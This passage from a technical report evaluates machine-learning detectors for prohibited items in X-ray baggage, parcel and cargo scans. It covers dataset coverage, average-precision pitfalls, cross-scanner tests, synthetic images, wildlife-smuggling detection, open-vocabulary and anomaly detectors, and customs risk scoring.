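| LDXray | 146,997 pairs | 12: phones, chargers, laptops, tablets, liquids, lighters, umbrellas | Two views of each bag |
| STCray | 46,642, of which 949 are harmless | 20, including explosives, guns, 3D-printed guns and bullets | Bags packed by researchers, on an airport security scanner |
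| MMXray | 52,124 | 28, including guns, grenades, fireworks and bottled liquids | Airports, subway stations and parcel lines, plus 3,000 composites |

Chinese teams produced most of these datasets, while STCray comes from the United Arab Emirates. The SIXray and OPIXray papers identify the scanner only as a "security inspection machine", so readers can't tell how closely it resembles a particular airport's scanner.

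### What average precision measures

Most published results use average precision. A detector's box usually counts as correct if it has the right class and its overlap with the human-drawn box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Recall is the share of listed items that the detector finds, much like the probability of detection. Precision is the share of its boxes that are correct.

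Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. As Cani and colleagues define it, average precision (AP) is the area under the curve that plots one against the other:

AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. Suppose a small test contains four guns and the detector draws five boxes. From the highest score to the lowest, they are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, and the detector never finds the fourth gun. Precision is 1 when it finds the first and second guns, 3/4 when it finds the third, and counts as 0 for the one it misses. The average precision for guns is therefore (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision is the plain average of these scores over all classes, so guns count as much as power banks.

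The result is a reasonable way to rank detectors on one collection, but it is a poor predictor of performance at a checkpoint. It averages over every threshold, while an airport has to choose one. It also depends on how many harmless images are in the test. If a system flags 90% of dangerous bags and 5% of harmless ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when half the bags are dangerous. In the earlier example, with ten dangerous bags in a million, only about one in 5,557 of the same system's alarms was correct. According to the comparison by Velayudhan and colleagues, every image in OPIXray and HiXray contains a labelled item, so a score on either doesn't measure how often the software would flag an entirely harmless bag.

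The box rule can also make a detector look worse than it is. If the software frames only the tip of a knife, the test counts this as a miss, although an officer who saw the frame would probably find the knife.

### A high average with a failing class

A detector's mean score can hide a class it handles badly. A detector that scores 0.95 on eleven classes and zero on the twelfth still has a mean of 0.87. In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues tested six detectors in 2023. On the part of PIDray's test set where each image shows a single item, all six had a mean above 0.80, but their scores for guns ranged from 0.09 to 0.51.

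| Class (PIDray, one item per image) | Deformable DETR | Faster R-CNN with Swin Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pliers | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Handcuffs | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Bullet | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Lighter | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Knife | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gun | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| Mean of all 12 classes | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Both detectors did worst on guns and next worst on knives, the two classes that matter most here. A buyer who saw only the bottom row would think both detectors were good.

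A shortage of images doesn't explain the failure. The training set has 2,178 guns, slightly more than the 2,096 handcuffs, which both detectors found almost perfectly. Guns aren't always hard to recognise either, since the same six detectors scored between 0.88 and 0.91 on SIXray's firearms. Cani and colleagues also found guns hard to detect in PIDray, which they attributed partly to the guns' complex shape. Shape can't be the whole explanation, because guns were among the easiest objects to detect in SIXray in the same study.

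The sizes of the guns are a better clue. According to Isaac-Medina and colleagues' figures, the typical gun in the supposedly easy part of the test set fills more than twice as much of the image as in the training set. In the part with deliberately hidden items, gun sizes nearly match those in the training set, and all six detectors did better on guns there (0.55 to 0.76) than in the easy part. The easy part probably shows different guns from the training set, or the same guns on a different scanner. If so, the detectors had learned to recognize a few particular guns rather than guns in general.

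In all the collections, missed items tended to be smaller than average. Software that misses small knives could therefore score well on a test with mostly large, clear examples.

### What the collections leave out

Explosives can have any shape, so they are hard to represent in a dataset of labelled outlines, and most of the class lists leave them out. STCray's explosives class has 6,491 labelled examples, but these show assembled devices, so a detector trained on them might not recognise explosive material on its own. In one published example, a system trained by Velayudhan and colleagues found a battery but missed an explosive in the same bag. They argue that any flag is enough to trigger an inspection, but this makes up for the missed explosive only if the inspection covers the whole bag.

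The labels for liquids have a similar problem. MMXray labels liquids by whether the bottle is plastic, glass or metal, while LDXray has classes such as "orange liquid" and "blue liquid". A harmless drink and a dangerous liquid in the same kind of bottle would get the same label. Software trained on these labels can find a bottle for someone to check, but it can't learn from them which liquids are dangerous.

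SIXray, PIDray, STCray and MMXray all have a gun class, but none has a separate class for loose gun parts, which are also scarce in the data available to manufacturers. Velayudhan and colleagues warn that a model trained on handguns may miss rifles because their structure is different, and 3D-printed guns because they appear in different colours on the screen. STCray gives 3D-printed guns their own class, with 3,329 examples, so a tester can at least score them separately.

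Parcels are also rare in these datasets, which mostly show passengers' bags or imitations of them. MMXray includes some scans from parcel sorting lines. LPIXray has 60,950 images from logistics, but its owners have not released it. Suitcase scans contain few car parts or boxes of medical supplies, so a detector trained on those scans may raise false alarms on such goods or miss an item behind them.

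The public collections are also of limited use for judging software on the newest checkpoint scanners. Every collection in the table holds flat images, while the APIDS products on ECAC's list work with CT scanners. Even among flat images, colours vary between collections, which *XSeg* describes as a severe constraint on how well models transfer.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

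Testing a detector on images from a different collection should show whether it can recognize knives in general or only those in the collection it was trained on, but few papers do this. Isaac-Medina and colleagues, for example, trained and tested each detector on the same collection. Researchers still mainly report small gains on familiar tests. In *DERA*, Michael, Alansari and colleagues (2026) improved a detector by 3.1 percentage points on PIDray, 1.6 on CLCXray, a collection of knives and liquids, and 2.4 on STCray.

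The EDS collection allows a limited version of the cross-test. Its researchers scanned prepared packages on three machines that differed in specification and wear. Cani and colleagues trained ten detectors on images from one scanner and tested them on images from another, in all six combinations. The table shows results for three of the ten detectors.

| Detector | Lowest score | Highest score | Mean of six tests |
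| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Co-DETR | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

On the other five collections, where training and test images came from the same source, these detectors scored between 0.73 and 0.93. Some of the difference may be due to the objects, since EDS has its own ten classes. But switching DINO's training images from the first scanner to the third raised its score on the second from 0.40 to 0.65. For an airport, this means a good result on one model of scanner, or on a new scanner, may not hold on another.

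Three detectors with extra parts designed for X-ray images averaged 0.42 to 0.45, worse than the plain YOLOv8. Scores were mostly higher on OPIXray, which has fewer than 9,000 images, than on HiXray, which has more than 45,000, so larger collections didn't produce better scores either.

Locating items in images from an entirely different collection was much harder. Velayudhan and colleagues trained five models on STCray and tested them on images from SIXray and PIDray, using only the classes those two datasets share. They measured how accurately the models located items, which is a different measure from average precision.

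| Model trained on STCray | Accuracy with the usual overlap rule | Accuracy with a looser rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DETR | 1.3% | 4.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| PSN, designed for changes of scanner | 3.2% | 6.7% |
| SDANet | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| STING-BEE | 8.7% | 21.5% |

These results are so low that an officer would get almost no help from the boxes. The box rule is part of the reason, since STING-BEE's accuracy more than doubled when the required overlap fell from a half to a quarter. But STING-BEE also did poorly when the team asked only which items an image contained, not where they were. On scans from other collections, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 35 out of 100. The older models it outperformed scored between 3 and 18.

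Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) later reported far better figures in *CRaFT-XDet*. They trained a detector on SIXray and, without further training, measured a mean average precision of 0.89 on OPIXray and 0.82 on HiXray. The second figure is hard to interpret because HiXray contains none of SIXray's six classes. SIXray also doesn't separate the four kinds of knife in OPIXray. The scores could make sense if the team merged or changed the classes, for example by treating every labelled object as a "threat", but then they wouldn't show that the detector can recognise particular weapons in a new setting. It is worth comparing the two datasets' class lists before accepting any cross-dataset score.

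### Staged bags, real bags and the Duke work

In 2019, Liang and colleagues at Duke University, with TSA funding, trained detectors on scans of staged bags, which had been packed with threats to produce training data. The detectors behaved differently on scans of real bags (the "stream of commerce"). A year later, Sigman and colleagues at Duke tried to correct this using unlabelled scans of real bags.

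A network trained on a mix of staged and real scans can learn to tell the two apart instead of learning to detect threats. Suppose a developer combines scans of 10,000 staged bags, all with threats, and 10,000 real bags, all without. A network could classify every scan correctly by recognising the suitcases and clothes used for staging. It would then fail to detect threats at an airport, where none of the bags are staged.

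Sigman and colleagues added two smaller networks, called discriminators, and trained them to distinguish staged backgrounds from real ones. One used features of the whole image, and the other used candidate regions within it. Training penalised the detector whenever a discriminator succeeded, which pushed the detector to discard features that revealed whether a bag was staged or real. The detector was also trained to find the labelled threats in the staged bags. The researchers aimed to reduce false alarms on real bags without losing the ability to detect threats.

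The method treats unlabelled scans as free of threats, which is nearly true at an airport but not always true of a dataset. Cani and colleagues report that another team re-examined the roughly one million SIXray images labelled as harmless and found prohibited items in 2,578 of them. More than a fifth of the images now known to contain a prohibited item were originally labelled harmless. A detector trained on the old labels would learn to ignore those items, and one that correctly flagged them in a test would be marked as raising false alarms.

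Like any stream-of-commerce data, the unlabelled scans can be used to estimate a false alarm rate but not a probability of detection, which still has to be measured with staged bags. PIDray avoids this limitation by adding known items to bags that travellers packed themselves. A covert test does much the same, and its results could be scored the same way if the operator kept the images.

*ALDI-ray* (2025) applies the same idea to changes of scanner, adapting a detector to a different scanner without labelled images from it. On EDS, it outperformed earlier adaptation methods and detectors trained only on the first scanner. This could help an airport that buys a new model of scanner, since the airport can collect thousands of unlabelled scans in a day. It would still need some bags with known threats to test the adapted detector.

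### Filling gaps with synthetic images

Developers who paste threats into scans of harmless bags have to get the physics right, and simply averaging the two pictures gets it wrong. If the bag lets through 60% of the X-rays at one point and the item would let through 50%, averaging gives 55%, as if the item let more X-rays through with a bag around it than on its own. The exponents in the attenuation law add up, so the two shares have to be multiplied:

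0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30

Wen and colleagues used this rule to make 3,000 images for MMXray. They cut out clean pictures of items from 28 classes and placed them only where they fitted entirely inside a bag or parcel. The images are still approximate, because the multiplication applies to measured X-ray intensity, whereas most public images are coloured pictures that a scanner has already processed.

Velayudhan and colleagues expanded STING-BEE's training data with about 25,000 images calculated from CT scans of threat items. A computer can turn a three-dimensional scan to any angle and calculate the flat image that an ordinary scanner would produce, so one scan provides many views. This could save considerable time when a new threat is discovered, because a laboratory would have to scan only a few examples before developers could begin training.

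The main objection to synthetic images is that they add only what their makers thought of. A program can use 15 guns, 1,000 bags and 100 positions in each bag to produce 1.5 million different images, but only 15 different guns appear in them. The images help the software recognise those guns in crowded bags and at odd angles, but they don't show it what other designs look like, and they don't help with a threat that isn't on the list. Synthetic data can therefore narrow a coverage gap, at least for items that somebody has scanned, but it can't reveal a specification gap.

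A detector may also learn to spot the editing, a risk CASRA warned about. Testing on images from the same program won't expose this, because they contain the same editing traces. Software inserted every labelled item in OPIXray, so a high score on that dataset could partly reflect such traces. One way to check is to use the same program to insert harmless objects, such as umbrellas, into bag images. If the detector flags many more of these bags than the originals, it is probably reacting to the editing.

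### Checking a dataset

The first step is to list the labels and compare them with the flagging rule. The table does this for three of the collections, using the six headings of the European list for cabin bags.

| Heading in the European list | SIXray | PIDray | STCray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guns and other devices that fire projectiles | Gun | Gun | Gun, 3D-printed gun |
| Stunning devices | None | Possibly sprayer | None |
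| Sharp objects | Knife, scissors | Knife, scissors | Knife, cutter, blade, razor, scissors, other sharp items |
| Workmen's tools | Wrench, pliers, 60 hammers | Wrench, pliers, hammer | Wrench, pliers, hammer, screwdriver |
| Blunt instruments | None | Baton | None |
| Explosives and incendiaries | None | Bullet | Explosive, bullet |

HiXray and LDXray would fill almost none of the table's cells, although their papers describe the classes as prohibited items. A filled cell shows only that the dataset contains something under that heading. For instance, PIDray's bullets fall under explosives and incendiaries because the European list puts ammunition there, but they do not help detect an explosive charge or an incendiary device. The inventory should list each entry in the rule with its number of training and test examples.

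Measuring the variety within each class requires counting the distinct objects as well as the images. *PIDray* reports that its team prepared between 2 and 15 examples of each of its 12 kinds of item. Its 47,677 images therefore show at most 180 of these objects, an average of at least 265 images per object. If a test used 15 guns and the software always found 12 of them and always missed the other three, its detection rate would be 80% however many images the testers took. Even if the 15 guns were a random selection, that result would be compatible with a detection rate for guns in general of anywhere from about 52% to 96%.

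Auditors should check the original paper for where a dataset's bags came from, because later descriptions can be wrong. Wei and colleagues, who introduced OPIXray, wrote that software inserted its items into the images. But Isaac-Medina and colleagues describe the collection as stream-of-commerce baggage, and Cani and colleagues write that inspectors staged the scenes at an airport. Anyone relying on either account would misjudge how well a score on OPIXray predicts performance on real bags. The source of the bags also limits what a dataset's harmless images can show. STCray's 949 harmless images are enough to estimate a false alarm rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points, but only for bags packed the way the researchers packed theirs.

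Labels need checking as well. Random sampling is an inefficient way to find errors like those in SIXray, where only about one in 400 supposedly harmless images contained a missed item. Reviewers can find errors faster by checking the images labelled harmless that a detector scores highest. These will include many of the labelling errors, along with the detector's false alarms.

The last check is for overlap between the training and test images. Exact copies can arise when researchers combine datasets, and a computer can find them easily. Velayudhan and colleagues point out that FSOD, a 20-class dataset, took its scans for 14 classes from OPIXray, HiXray and EDS. A developer who trained on those three and tested on FSOD could be testing on training images.

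Overlap is harder to spot when the training and test sets contain the same knife in different bags, or different views of the same bag. Suppose 90% of the items in a test also appear in the training images, and the software finds 95% of those but only 60% of new ones. The measured detection rate will be 91.5%, even though the software finds only 60% of unfamiliar items. To prevent this, developers have to keep all images of the same object in one set, and likewise all images of the same bag. They can do so only if whoever made the scans recorded which object and which bag each one shows.

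## Software for items outside the original list

A dataset can pass all those checks and still teach a detector nothing about items missing from its list. To detect those items, developers can add a category, which requires scans of the new item, or name one in words, which requires only a word or phrase. They can also have the software flag whatever looks unusual, which requires no knowledge of the item but has the most trouble with false alarms. All the systems below use machine learning.

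### Adding a category for smuggled animals

Airports and mail centres use the RTT110, a CT scanner made by the US company Rapiscan, to look for explosives. Wildlife officers in Australia want to stop smugglers from sending native reptiles and birds abroad, and from bringing in foreign species that could harm farms and ecosystems. In *Detecting illegal wildlife trafficking via real time tomography 3D X-ray imaging*, Pirotta, Shen and colleagues (2022) tested whether new software could enable the same scanner to detect smuggled animals. Several members of the team worked for Rapiscan.

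Between October 2020 and July 2021, researchers scanned 85 dead animals at a mail centre in Sydney. A wildlife hospital supplied carcasses, some from smuggling seizures, and the team bought fish at a market. They made 459 scans in five settings, ranging from the animal alone to the animal in mock luggage. Only lizards, fish and birds had enough scans for training, which left 294 scans of 13 species.

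The software picks out the parts of the three-dimensional image that have the density of organic material and measures 27 features of each part, such as its size and length. A random forest of 160 decision trees then classifies each part by vote as a lizard, a fish, a bird or something else. Random forests are an older kind of machine learning than the deep networks in most APIDS products.

| | Lizards | Fish | Birds | Overall |
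| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans with an animal | 145 | 70 | 79 | 294 |
| Probability of detection | 81% | 78% | 87% | 82% |
| False alarm rate on 4,088 bags without animals | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The three false alarm rates add up to the overall rate, so each new category brought its own false alarms.

The team trained the software on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, and did this five times. Each animal had more than five scans on average, and the paper mentions no rule for keeping all scans of one animal in either the training data or the test data, so the 82% figure may be too high for animals that are new to the software.

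The other 165 scans, which included turtles and snakes, were not used in this first version. Software with no snake class might label a snake as a lizard, which would still get the parcel opened, or it might not flag the snake at all. Testing the software on the unused scans could easily have shown which happens, but the published results cover only the three trained classes.

### Real smuggled parcels

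The software did much worse on real parcels. In *Detect and Trace*, Meagher, Cincotta and colleagues (2026) describe a field trial from July 2023 to January 2024 in which they scanned 48 parcels that officers had picked out as suspicious. The parcels came from 18 consignments and held 116 animals. The random forest raised an alarm on 10 of the 48 parcels (21%), and a newer neural-network version did so on 27 (56%).

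Meagher and colleagues suggest that the training scans were less cluttered than real parcels. They also noticed that some small geckos were harder to see than the larger lizards. Some animals, including 15 crayfish and a turtle, belonged to no class the software was trained on. But the crayfish were all in one consignment, and so was the turtle, so these animals can account for fewer than half of either version's misses.

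The trial included no harmless parcels, so it gives no false alarm rate. The newer version may have done better partly because it raises more alarms on everything. Meagher and colleagues credit the 78 extra lizard examples in its training data, but the change of method could also explain the improvement. Because officers had already found every parcel suspicious, the trial can't show whether the software would catch animals that people miss.

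The results look better when counted by consignment. The newer version raised an alarm on at least one parcel in 16 of the 18. If officers can link parcels from the same sender, one alarm may lead them to the rest.

### What each new category costs

A second Australian study, funded by Rapiscan, added shark fins, seahorses and sea cucumbers. According to Mongabay's *Thinking how traffickers think* (2026), the team spent six months packing just under 6,000 bags, about 3,500 of which held one or more of 68 specimens. The software detected 95% to 96% of the shark fins and seahorses but only 86% of the sea cucumbers, which vary more in shape.

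*AI Tech Could Spot Smuggled Seahorses in Suitcases*, in ECO Magazine, reports a false alarm rate of 13%, mostly from seahorses. At a hypothetical mail centre that handles 10,000 harmless parcels a day, staff would have to clear about 1,300 false alarms a day, compared with 160 at the rate in the 2022 study. The team tested the software on images not used for training, but with only 68 specimens in 3,500 bags, a new image could easily show a specimen that also appeared in the training images.

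Pirotta (2026) points out in *Seahorses and shark fins are illegally trafficked* that wildlife trafficking affects around 4,000 species. Packing and scanning specimens takes several months for every three categories, so no laboratory will cover them all. Broad classes such as "lizard" help only if the specimens are varied enough to represent the other species in the class.

Deployment has been slow. An official quoted in the Department of Agriculture, Fisheries and Forestry's *World leading research detection wildlife trafficking* called the scanner and its algorithms "very effective", which seems inconsistent with the first version's 21% in the field trial. In June 2026 Pirotta still described front-line use of the marine software as the next step. The software also needs CT scanners. A specialist in X-ray images told Mongabay that all major airports now have them for hold luggage, but *Where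 are you hiding the pangolins?*, a review of border screening tools, warns that their cost may be a problem for countries at risk of trafficking.

### Naming a category in words

An open-vocabulary detector lets the user type the name of an item instead of collecting scans of it. It has one network that turns each region of an image into a list of numbers, called a vector, and another that turns a word or phrase into a vector of the same length. Developers train the system on huge numbers of captioned photographs, so that a picture of a violin and the word "violin" end up with similar vectors. The detector then compares each region z with each word w by the cosine of the angle between them:

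similarity = (z · w) / (|z| |w|)

The region gets the label of the word with the highest similarity. Adding a category means adding a word.

Matching an image's vector to the closest word works well on photographs but badly on X-rays. A photograph shows an object's surface, while an X-ray shows its thickness and materials, and anything in front of or behind it. An X-ray of a violin therefore gets a different vector from a photograph of one, and "violin" may no longer be the closest word.

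In an invented example with two-number vectors, the word "violin" is (1, 0) and the word "bottle" is (0, 1). A photograph of a violin is (0.9, 0.3), which is much closer to "violin", but an X-ray of the same violin is (0.3, 0.9), which is much closer to "bottle".

| Compared with the X-ray of the violin | Vector | Similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word "violin" | (1, 0) | 0.32 |
| The word "bottle" | (0, 1) | 0.95 |
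| An X-ray of another violin | (0.5, 0.8) | 0.97 |
| An X-ray of a bottle | (−0.2, 0.9) | 0.86 |

A photo-trained detector misidentifies items when it matches an X-ray to words, but identifies them correctly when it matches the X-ray to other X-rays. *Superpowering Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors for X-ray Vision* (Garcia-Fernandez, Vaquero and colleagues, 2025) presents RAXO, a method based on this observation. RAXO leaves the detector unchanged and replaces the word vectors with vectors from example images.

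If RAXO has X-rays of the named item, it uses up to 30 of them. Otherwise it searches the web for photographs and discards any in which a detector can't confidently find the item. A language model then names the item's main material, such as wood for a violin, and RAXO fills the item's outline with the average X-ray colour of that material to make a rough imitation of an X-ray. Because the fill is a single colour, this probably works better for a wooden spoon than for an object identified by its internal parts.

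### Scores with and without X-rays of the item

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues tested RAXO on six public collections with several detectors. The table gives the average precision, out of 100, for Grounding DINO, the best of these detectors. The scores use a stricter overlap rule than most of those quoted earlier, so they are lower.

| Collection | Photo-trained detector alone | RAXO with no X-rays of the named items | RAXO with X-rays of the named items |
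| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DET-COMPASS | 13.4 | 14.0 | 47.9 |
| PIXray | 12.9 | 16.1 | 36.9 |
| DvXray | 10.0 | 12.4 | 22.6 |
| CLCXray | 6.7 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| HiXray | 7.0 | 7.9 | 17.1 |
| PIDray | 10.9 | 13.4 | 16.5 |
| Mean | 10.2 | 11.8 | 27.2 |

The middle column shows the relevant scores for a threat that nobody has scanned, and they are barely better than those of the detector alone. Most of the gain came from having X-rays of the item, which an open vocabulary was supposed to make unnecessary.

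The team also tried mixtures with X-rays for only some classes. With X-rays for half the classes, the mean was 19.8, almost exactly halfway between 11.8 and 27.2. The other mixtures and the other three detectors follow the same straight line to within about 0.4 points. X-rays of one class therefore seem to help very little with the others, so an agency can't expect a large library of knife and bottle X-rays to help much with an item outside it.

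On PIXray, a single X-ray of each item raised the score by 6.5 points, about twice the gain from converted photographs. An agency that learns of a new threat would do well to scan even one safe replica before relying on the threat's name to detect it.

Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues also compared RAXO with OVXD, the method in *Open-Vocabulary X-ray Prohibited Item Detection via Fine-tuning CLIP* (2024). OVXD trains on X-rays of some classes so that it can match words to images of other classes. Both methods had to find four items in PIXray without having used X-rays of them. The comparison used the ordinary half-overlap rule for scoring.

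| Method | Scissors | Wrench | Pliers | Battery | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OVXD | 16.9 | 46.2 | 6.4 | 14.6 | 21.0 |
| RAXO with the same underlying detector (BARON) | 18.2 | 39.4 | 22.0 | 8.3 | 22.0 |
| RAXO with Grounding DINO | 49.7 | 61.6 | 51.5 | 11.3 | 43.5 |

With the same underlying detector, the two methods perform about equally. RAXO's large lead in the bottom row comes from a better photo-trained detector. This is partly encouraging, because those detectors keep improving and RAXO can use a new one without retraining. The battery results are worrying, since no method scored even 15. Many batteries are plain blocks or cylinders, while scissors, wrenches and pliers have distinctive outlines that photographs show well.

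### Models that answer questions about a scan

STING-BEE and OneFocus are vision-language models, which take in an image and answer questions about it in words. Their developers started from general models and trained them further on X-rays with written descriptions, so the models learn directly how words relate to X-rays. According to Wen and colleagues, STING-BEE learned from template captions and multiple-choice questions. For OneFocus, they wrote more varied captions and added open-ended questions and deliberately misleading questions that offer a plausible wrong answer.

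This addresses the mismatch between photographs and X-rays, but the evidence on new categories is thin. STING-BEE's poor results on SIXray and PIDray were for classes it had trained on, so they don't show how it handles unseen ones. Wen and colleagues report that OneFocus generalises well across domains, but this mainly concerns where the images come from. Their captions cover all 28 classes in their collection, so a score on that collection only measures performance on familiar classes. Peng and colleagues report that their two-view model is robust to unseen categories, but they trained it on images from LDXray, which has no guns or knives, so the result is little evidence of how the model handles weapons.

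Somebody still has to choose the words to prompt any of these systems. If nobody has prompted an open-vocabulary detector to look for a certain kind of device, it has the same specification gap as a fixed list that omits the device, although the gap is much quicker to close once somebody notices it. A user could ask a vision-language model a vaguer question, such as whether a bag contains anything dangerous. The answer would depend on what the model had learned to associate with danger, which an auditor can't read as they could read a list. The only way to check those associations would be to test the model with items that the training data left out.

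### Flagging whatever is unusual

Anomaly detection doesn't require developers to specify threats in advance. A common version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short code and then rebuilds the scan from it. Developers train it only on normal scans. The code is too short to hold every detail, so the network relies on patterns learned from normal contents and tends to rebuild unfamiliar objects badly.

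*GANomaly* (2018), an influential design that its developers tried on X-ray security images, adds a second encoder that compresses the rebuilt scan again. The anomaly score can then be the distance between the two codes:

A(x) = |E₁(x) − E₂(x′)|

where x is the original scan, x′ the rebuilt one, and E₁ and E₂ the two encoders. To set a threshold, a tester can run 1,000 ordinary bags that the network has not trained on and put the threshold just below the 50th highest score. The false alarm rate on similar bags will then be about 5%. The tester needs no threats for this step.

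Software can also learn what is normal in other ways. The 2020 survey *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* describes a system that fits a many-dimensional bell curve to the features of normal images and scores each new image by its distance from the centre. In a thesis on cargo containers, McEldowney uses "teacher" networks and a "student" network trained to copy their output on normal images. Where the student's output differs from the teachers', the image probably shows something unlike what was in the student's training images.

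### Results on cargo and baggage

Bipin Gaikwad and colleagues at Tufts University trained their cargo system with invented anomalies. Orange's *Contraband AI efficiently detects anomalies in shipping containers* describes how a program projected three-dimensional shapes into X-rays of normal cargo such as tyres and wine bottles, and the network learned to tell the altered images from the originals. This is self-supervised learning, since the program supplies the labels and no person has to draw boxes. The researchers began with simple cylinders and stars, and later introduced shapes resembling coin purses, tusks and jugs. Gaikwad said the model could detect and locate anomalies it had not encountered in training.

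Orange gives an accuracy of 98% across several real and synthetic datasets. Overall accuracy doesn't measure the probability of detection. The new shapes may also have been easier to detect than new objects would be, if the same program inserted them and the network had learned to spot the program's editing.

Another cargo study, *Enhancing GANomaly Based Anomaly Detection*, had a much weaker result. One version had an area under the ROC curve of 0.75, meaning that a random anomalous image had a 75% chance of scoring higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal images would catch only about 25% of anomalous ones. The study reports that faint anomalies and complicated normal cargo caused the most trouble.

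In *Unsupervised Anomaly Instance Segmentation for Baggage Threat Recognition*, Hassan, Akçay and colleagues (2021) trained a network to reconstruct normal baggage contents and treated anything it could not reconstruct as a possible threat. Because the training used no labelled threats, every kind of threat was in effect new to the system. They tested it on four public datasets without retraining.

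| Collection | Mean average precision |
| --- | --- |
| GDXray | 0.86 |
| SIXray | 0.79 |
| OPIXray | 0.75 |
| COMPASS-XP | 0.54 |

Most of these scores are respectable for a system that has never had a labelled example of a gun or knife. The lowest came from COMPASS-XP, which has by far the most object classes (369 in about 1,900 images), and this fits the main objection to the method.

### Rare and harmless objects

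Luggage is so varied that many bags contain something unusual. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of harmless object, each found in only one bag in 20,000. About 4.9% of bags would contain at least one of them. Software that flagged every such object would produce about 49,000 false alarms per million bags, while perhaps ten of those million bags would hold a threat.

Developers could train on more ordinary bags, which are easy to collect because nobody has to label them. In the same example, a training set of 20,000 bags would miss about 37% of the rare kinds, while a set of 100,000 would miss fewer than 1%. But one or two examples may not be enough to make an object look normal, and shops sell new products all the time. Two familiar objects can also form an unfamiliar shape when one lies across the other. *X-SSL*, which proposes a way around these problems, says that unsupervised methods often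 fail to separate threats from harmless items for such reasons.

The software can also miss a threat inside an ordinary product, because the threat may not look unusual on a scanner. If it doesn't, no threshold will separate it from normal goods. The 2024 incendiary parcels may have been an example.

Anomaly detection makes most sense where normal contents vary little. An empty container is the easiest case, and *Towards Automatic Threat Detection* describes an early system that learned to tell empty freight containers from loaded ones. A container full of identical tyres is nearly as easy, because an extra object breaks the pattern. A courier's parcels are much closer to luggage, with contents that vary widely.

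Software can use the declared contents to sort mixed cargo into more uniform groups. If a shipper declares wine, the software can compare the scan with earlier scans of wine rather than furniture. An unlisted threat or a false declaration could then show up as a mismatch. But this depends on accurate and specific declarations. A declaration of "gifts" or "household goods" gives the software almost nothing to compare the scan with, and many mismatches will be clerical errors.

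Another approach adds a second stage. *Evaluation of a Dual Convolutional Neural Network Architecture for Object-wise Anomaly Detection* (2019) describes a system that first isolates the objects in a bag and then judges each one as normal or anomalous, so an odd arrangement of ordinary things has less effect on the result. The paper cites an experiment in which security officers did better when they checked that each object was harmless, as with a permitted list, than when they looked for threats.

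The second stage could also be a person or another machine. In an invented example, the first stage flags 80% of threats and 10% of harmless bags, and the second keeps 90% of the real threats and dismisses 90% of the false alarms. Together they catch 72% of threats with a false alarm rate of 1%. Actual rates would depend on what the second stage looks for. If it clears everything that is not on a list, it will clear any unlisted threat that the first stage flagged. GAO found the same weakness in US trace detectors.

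### Testing with withheld categories

An auditor can test any of these approaches by withholding whole categories. For example, the developer removes every image of batteries from the training data, trains the software, and then tests it on bags that contain batteries. Some public collections are already split this way. Cani and colleagues list FSOD, with 15 classes for training and five new ones for evaluation, and Xray-PI, with four for training and three for evaluation.

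Removing only the batteries' labels is not enough. An ordinary detector would learn to ignore the batteries, as with SIXray's unlabelled items, and an anomaly detector would learn to treat them as normal.

The tester should then fix the false alarm rate on ordinary bags before measuring detection. Most of these studies report average precision instead. Even at a fixed rate, some test bags will raise an alarm for an unrelated reason. If harmless bags alarm at a rate f, and bags with the withheld item alarm at a rate d, the share of items that the software caught because of the item itself is roughly

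(d − f) / (1 − f)

With f at 5% and d at 12%, that is only about 7%. A report of "12% of unknown threats detected" would be true but misleading.

Detecting knives after withholding them from the training data is a fairly easy test. The data probably still contains scissors and razors, which are also thin, edged pieces of metal. A detector first trained on ordinary photos has already seen many knives, though not in X-rays. The researchers may also have chosen their method or its settings with objects like knives in mind. None of this applies to a threat that looks like nothing in the data. The tester can get closer to that case by removing more kinds of objects from the training data.

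| What the tester removes from training | Related items that remain |
| --- | --- |
| One type of knife | Other knives |
| All knives | Scissors, razors and other blades |
| All sharp objects | Guns and metal tools |
| All metal weapons and tools | Items of other materials, such as bottled liquids |

If detection of knives falls steeply from one row to the next, the software was relying on items similar to the withheld one, and it will probably do badly on an item that resembles nothing in its training data.

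The number of withheld categories also limits the conclusion. Suppose the software does well on four of the five new classes in a collection such as FSOD. Even if those five were chosen at random, the true share of new categories on which the software does well could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%. More images of the same classes wouldn't narrow that range, just as more images don't make up for a small number of distinct guns in a test set. In practice, testers pick items they can obtain and scan, which are most likely to resemble something already in the data.

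These tests also don't cover deliberate attempts to fool the software, although researchers have shown that people can design objects to mislead X-ray detectors. The tester has to think of the item to withhold, just as the user of an open-vocabulary detector has to think of the word to enter. Random inspection therefore remains a useful second way to find threats that nobody has imagined. The tests become more demanding if someone outside the development team chooses the items and keeps them secret until the developers have finalized the threshold.

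## Customs models trained on past inspections

Customs services also open some shipments at random, and researchers have tested what happens to a risk-scoring model without these random inspections. The machine-learning models in these tests score each shipment's record instead of an image, and officers then open the few per cent with the highest scores.

### From a declaration to a score

*DATE* (Kim, Tsai and colleagues, 2020) describes a model developed with the World Customs Organization (WCO) and the Nigeria Customs Service. The team used 1,932,151 Nigerian import declarations from 2013 to 2017. Each declaration listed the importer, broker, country, customs office, tariff code for the goods, quantity, weight, value and taxes. The team added ratios such as value per kilogram and marked importers whose past fraud rate was in the top tenth. A parcel's record usually also names the sender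 and describes the goods in words, but DATE uses neither.

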